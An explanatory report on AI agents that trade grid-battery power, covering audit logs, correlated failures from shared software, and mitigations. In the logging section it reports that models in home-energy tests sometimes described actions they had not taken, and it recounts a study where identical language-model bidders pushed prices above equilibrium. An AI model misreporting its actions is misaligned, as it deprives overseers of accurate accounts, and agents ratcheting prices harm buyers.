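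New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by about mid-November. They should show for the first time how many of the state's utilities use language models, and for what, but not what an agent did on a particular evening. The order is addressed to utilities, so it may not cover an independent company that trades a battery's output.

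Assigning fault for a wrong dispatch requires a log of more than the agent's final answer. The right-hand column below applies each record to the sale of 50 MWh from a battery that held 40 MWh.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every figure the agent read, with its source and time | Whether the battery reported 60 MWh or the agent misread 40 |
| Model version, instructions and available tools | Whether a recent change introduced the mistake |
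| Each tool call and its result | Whether the solver received the wrong charge or returned the wrong schedule |
| Each check, its limits and its result | Whether a check passed the sale, or somebody had switched it off |
| The screen the approver saw | Whether it showed the age of the figure and the possible loss |
| Who approved, when, and how long the request was open | Whether the trader had time to review it |
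| The bid or setpoint sent, and the metered response | Whether the battery did what the software commanded |
| Changes to settings and permissions, with the account that made them | Whether someone had widened the agent's authority |

The agent's explanation of its decision can help an investigator but can't replace these records, because model outputs in the home-energy tests sometimes described actions the models had not taken. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to write to the log. The log has to contain the original outputs, because a supplier may withdraw a hosted model and investigators can't count on being able to rerun the decision.

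Data storage is not much of an obstacle. If the record of each decision takes up 50 kilobytes, 14,400 decisions a day take up 0.72 gigabytes, or about 260 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

How long companies keep the records matters more. The AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for high-risk systems for at least six months. Hornsdale's wrong setting dates from July 2019, and the court gave its judgment in 2022. An owner who deleted its logs after six months would have had none from that July by the time the case reached court.

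## Whether failures stay local when many batteries use the same software

The mistaken sale of 50 MWh cost the battery's owner $9,200, while the grid operator only had to find 50 MW elsewhere for 12 minutes. One battery can push the voltage on a weak line outside its limits, but a large grid can easily absorb the loss of 50 MW. Agents could destabilise a whole grid only if many batteries made the same mistake at once, and shared software makes that more likely.

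### How fast the frequency changes

Suppose ten 50 MW batteries all stop discharging at once. The grid is suddenly short of 500 MW, and at first the difference comes from the energy stored in spinning generators. If that energy is E, the missing power is ΔP and the nominal frequency is f₀, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. On a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) stored, the rate is

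50 × 500 / (2 × 100,000) = 0.125 Hz per second

The same loss has very different effects on grids of different sizes. The stored energies below are round numbers for illustration.

| Grid | Energy in spinning machines | Initial fall | Time to lose 0.5 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small island | 10,000 MW·s | 1.25 Hz per second | 0.4 seconds |
| Example grid | 100,000 MW·s | 0.125 Hz per second | 4 seconds |
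| Large interconnected grid | 1,000,000 MW·s | 0.0125 Hz per second | 40 seconds |

In practice, automatic reserves slow the fall in frequency, usually within seconds, and slower corrections then bring it back to 50 Hz. If the reserves are too small or too late, relays disconnect blocks of customers. AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) calls this a last-resort "safety net" and warns that rooftop solar is weakening it. On a sunny day, some of the circuits the relays would disconnect carry little load or feed power into the grid.

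Operators size their reserves for the largest loss that a single fault is likely to cause. In a hypothetical example, AEMO uses a limit of 700 MW, and each battery can charge or discharge at up to 50 MW. If ten batteries stopped together while fully discharging, the loss would be within the limit, but fifteen would exceed it. Eight would also exceed it if they switched from full discharge to full charge, because each would then change the balance by 100 MW.

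A large grid also has more plants to share the response, but sharing it depends on the lines between regions. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) warns that Queensland and South Australia may control frequency less well if they are cut off from the rest of the network. Even when Queensland is connected, a large loss of generation further south could destabilise its link to New South Wales if that link is already near its limit. The effect of battery failures therefore depends on where the batteries are as well as how many fail.

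### Australian batteries that share a bidding program

The best evidence on shared software is *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), a study of 52 large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Their bidding software uses conventional optimisers, not language models. Eschenbaum linked 42 of the batteries to 11 software providers using public sources. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the capacity whose provider was known.

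The study first measured how closely pairs of batteries moved together over each day. The table gives average correlations after July 2025, when AEMO began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. A correlation of 1 means that two batteries moved in perfect step, and 0 means that their movements were unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Level of bids | Timing of bid changes |
|---|---|---|
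| Same provider, same region | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Batteries with the same provider tended to change their bids at the same times, even in different regions, while batteries with different providers hardly did.

Similar bids don't prove that competitors are coordinating, because two owners whose software uses the same forecast will bid alike even if each program maximizes only its own customer's profit. Eschenbaum therefore looked for batteries that passed up profitable sales in the evening peak. The study took 15,882 cases in which a battery had priced some of its power just above the market price, and used a copy of the market's solver to calculate what would have happened if the battery had offered part of that power for less. The owner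 would often have sold more, but the extra supply would have lowered the price for everyone else.

A battery's restraint makes sense if

owner's gain + λ × change in profit for other owners with the same provider ≤ 0

where λ is the weight that the bid appears to give to the other owners' profits. Suppose that selling more would earn the owner $500 and cost other customers of the same provider $700. If λ is 0, the battery should sell. If it holds back, λ must be at least 500/700, or 0.71.

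The estimates of λ were 0.75 or higher, and mostly 1, when a provider ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30% the study found no such effect, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. Eschenbaum estimates that the effect costs consumers AU$5.5 million a year.

Private contracts or battery wear could have made the extra sales less attractive than they looked. To explain most of the results, this hidden cost would have to be implausibly large. For Mosaic at shares of 30% to 40%, however, AU$8 per MWh would be enough, which is less than the AU$11 by which the study's estimates of the value of stored energy can vary. In 500 comparisons, groups of batteries with different providers also did not explain the restraint. These findings are inferences from bids, so they can't show what in the software produces the effect.

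The study also doesn't test physical stability, and it leaves out six days of extreme prices, when a shared error might matter most. AEMO's solver sets how much power to take from each battery, and the batteries ramp to their targets, so large batteries that bid alike do not all start discharging without control. The study does show that one provider's software, Autobidder, ran 14 of the batteries, with a combined 2,320 MW. If a fault stopped all 14 while they were discharging at full power, the frequency of the example grid would start to fall at 0.58 Hz per second. This is a worst case, since they would rarely all be at full output.

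According to the trade publication PYMNTS, the Australian Energy Market Commission considers restricting automatic bidding problematic because the market is too complex to manage without bidding software and the software often lowers prices.

### A market of identical language models

Language models can also push prices up when they all bid in the same market. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulated ten households selling solar power to ten neighbours over 100 daily auctions, with GPT-5-mini making every bid. Buyers could always buy from the grid at 20 cents per kWh, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents, so the theoretical equilibrium was 15 cents.

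The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Sellers whose last price had been accepted asked for slightly more, and buyers agreed because they would otherwise have paid 20 cents. With a simple trial-and-error program in place of the language model, the price settled at about 16.5 cents.

The amount of energy traded stayed high throughout, so the shared behaviour moved money from buyers to sellers without disturbing supply. Lotfi and colleagues used the same model in every language-model run, so their results can't show whether a mixture of models would have kept the price down.

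### How one error could reach many batteries

An error can reach many batteries at once by at least four routes:

- **A model update.** A new version confuses charging with discharging, and every battery that uses it does the opposite of what its owner intended.
- **A price or weather feed.** The feed reports a missing price as zero, and every agent plans to charge in that hour.
- **A vendor's cloud service.** The service fails, and every battery that depends on it stops.
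- **A market notice.** An ambiguous notice limits batteries in one region, and agents elsewhere apply the limit too.

The first three also affect conventional software. Misreading a notice is a newer risk, because a conventional optimiser doesn't read notices. People also misread notices, but fifty traders are less likely than fifty copies of one model to make the same mistake within a minute.

Shared forecasting errors already affect the Australian grid. AEMO reports that when several wind and solar farms deliver less than forecast, the frequency often moves close to the edge of its normal range and sometimes beyond it, even though no equipment has failed. Batteries slow the drift but can't bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, and they may use up reserve that the grid would need if a power station then failed.

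Manufacturers are another shared source of faults, because only a few supply the inverters for Australia's batteries, wind farms and solar farms. In 2025 AEMO reported that plants from one major manufacturer were not providing the expected automatic frequency response. It added that manufacturers' software updates are hard to model and can make existing problems worse.

### Devices that have already acted together

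The closest precedent for a fleet of battery agents is aggregators' software. AEMO has seen some aggregators change the output of their small batteries in a single step at the start of a trading interval, because their software responds to the new price. Large power stations, by contrast, ramp gradually between targets. At some prices, an aggregator's batteries may switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power, or the reverse. The fleets are still too small for this to affect grid frequency materially, but few rules limit how fast they may respond.

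If 100,000 home batteries each switch from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW at the same moment, the balance between supply and demand changes by 1,000 MW. On the example grid, the frequency would start to rise at 0.25 Hz per second. This would happen without any malfunction, and switching would have been right for each battery's owner.

Data centres show how a shared setting can have the same effect. Much computing equipment tolerates a voltage below 70% of nominal for only 20 milliseconds, but faults on transmission lines typically last 80 to 220 milliseconds. Data centres may therefore switch to backup power together when the voltage dips. AEMO calculates that by 2030 one fault near western Sydney could disconnect about 1,500 MW of data centres if new sites don't meet a proposed standard. Korte writes on the Australian Energy Market Commission's website that large loads have already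 disconnected together in the United States.

Many grid batteries share a weakness, which is that they respond slowly to a change in frequency after a nearby fault. According to AEMO, a significant proportion of Australia's fleet takes half a second to a second to respond, because the batteries' controls briefly hold output at its pre-fault level. The frequency on the small island in the table could fall by more than 0.6 Hz in half a second.

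Network companies have also deliberately controlled many devices at once. On 10 December 2025, three companies in Victoria tested an emergency command, sent over the internet, that reduces the output of rooftop solar panels. More than 90% of the sites responded, which cut output by 54 MW. The same command sent by mistake could also cut output at many sites at once.

None of these cases involved a language model. They show that ordinary software already makes devices act together, and that its effect on the grid depends mainly on how much capacity it controls.

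### Whether different models would help

Using different language models for different batteries seems an obvious way to keep the batteries from failing together. A simulated nuclear control room study by Lee, Choi and colleagues provides some support, since agents based on different models failed in largely different cases.

Suppose an agent makes a serious error on 1% of days. If one model runs all ten batteries, the grid loses 500 MW on three or four days a year. If two models run five batteries each and their errors are independent, the outcome changes:

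| Arrangement | Days with 250 MW lost | Days with 500 MW lost |
|---|---|---|
| One model | None | 3.7 a year |
| Two independent models | 7.2 a year | 1 in 27 years |
| Two models, with a shared feed that misleads both on one day in 500 | About 7 a year | 1 in 16 months |

The second model replaces large failures with about twice as many failures of half the size. Although this doesn't reduce the average power lost, it is better for a grid whose reserves can cover 250 MW but not 500 MW.

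As the last row shows, a shared feed that misleads both models on only one day in 500 makes the 500 MW losses about 20 times as frequent as with fully independent models, though still only about a fifth as frequent as with one model. But if most serious errors come from the feed, an owner who pays for a second model and keeps a single price feed gains little. The models may also share training data and misread an ambiguous notice in the same way, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

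### Other ways to limit a shared failure

**Staggered updates** limit how many batteries a faulty version can reach. A company with 50 batteries of 50 MW each could install a new version on five, wait a week, and continue if nothing went wrong. A fault would then affect 250 MW instead of 2,500 MW. The week may not include a price spike, so faults that appear only during spikes could still get through. The other 45 batteries also need the old version in the meantime, which a supplier of hosted models may not offer. AEMO stresses that large new batteries should similarly be allowed to use more of their capacity only as they pass tests.

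**Random delays** suit home devices. If 100,000 home batteries each start discharging at 5 kW at a random moment within five minutes, their total output rises by about 1.7 MW per second instead of jumping by 500 MW at once. Each owner loses an average of two and a half minutes of income. Since 2022, Great Britain has required smart chargers for electric cars to include a random delay, which is up to ten minutes by default. Such a delay must not apply to frequency response, which is useful only if it is fast. Large batteries can instead ramp between targets, as they are already expected to do under Australian rules.

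**A cap on capacity** would limit how much one system may control. If the grid can safely lose 700 MW, the cap would be 350 MW, or seven of the example batteries, because a battery that switches from full discharge to full charge changes its output by twice its capacity. Autobidder and Mosaic each run more than six times the 350 MW cap in Australia. The cap could be higher if separate controllers prevented sudden switches. In 2025 AEMO and the transmission companies were discussing, only in general terms, a limit on the size of a battery behind a single plant controller. That limit would not cap the total capacity of an agent that sends instructions to many controllers.

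The 30% threshold in Eschenbaum's study is a poor substitute, because it concerns competition. As more batteries connect, a provider could stay below 30% and still control several thousand megawatts.

AEMO also suggests that the market could reject changed bids while the operator is intervening to keep the grid secure. Otherwise, automatic programs might respond to each intervention with new bids.

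**Local fallback settings** are already in use. Under AEMO's guidelines, a large plant must shut down automatically if its internal communications fail for 30 seconds, or twice within an hour. This protects the grid from a plant that nobody can control, but AEMO warns that one communications failure could shut down several plants, with a combined capacity larger than the grid is prepared to lose. The plants therefore reduce their output gradually. If ten 50 MW batteries take ten minutes to stop, the grid loses 50 MW a minute, which gives other plants time to replace it. AEMO is reviewing whether these rules still suit larger plants.

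A battery that loses contact only with its agent doesn't need to stop at all, because it can return to its last approved schedule.
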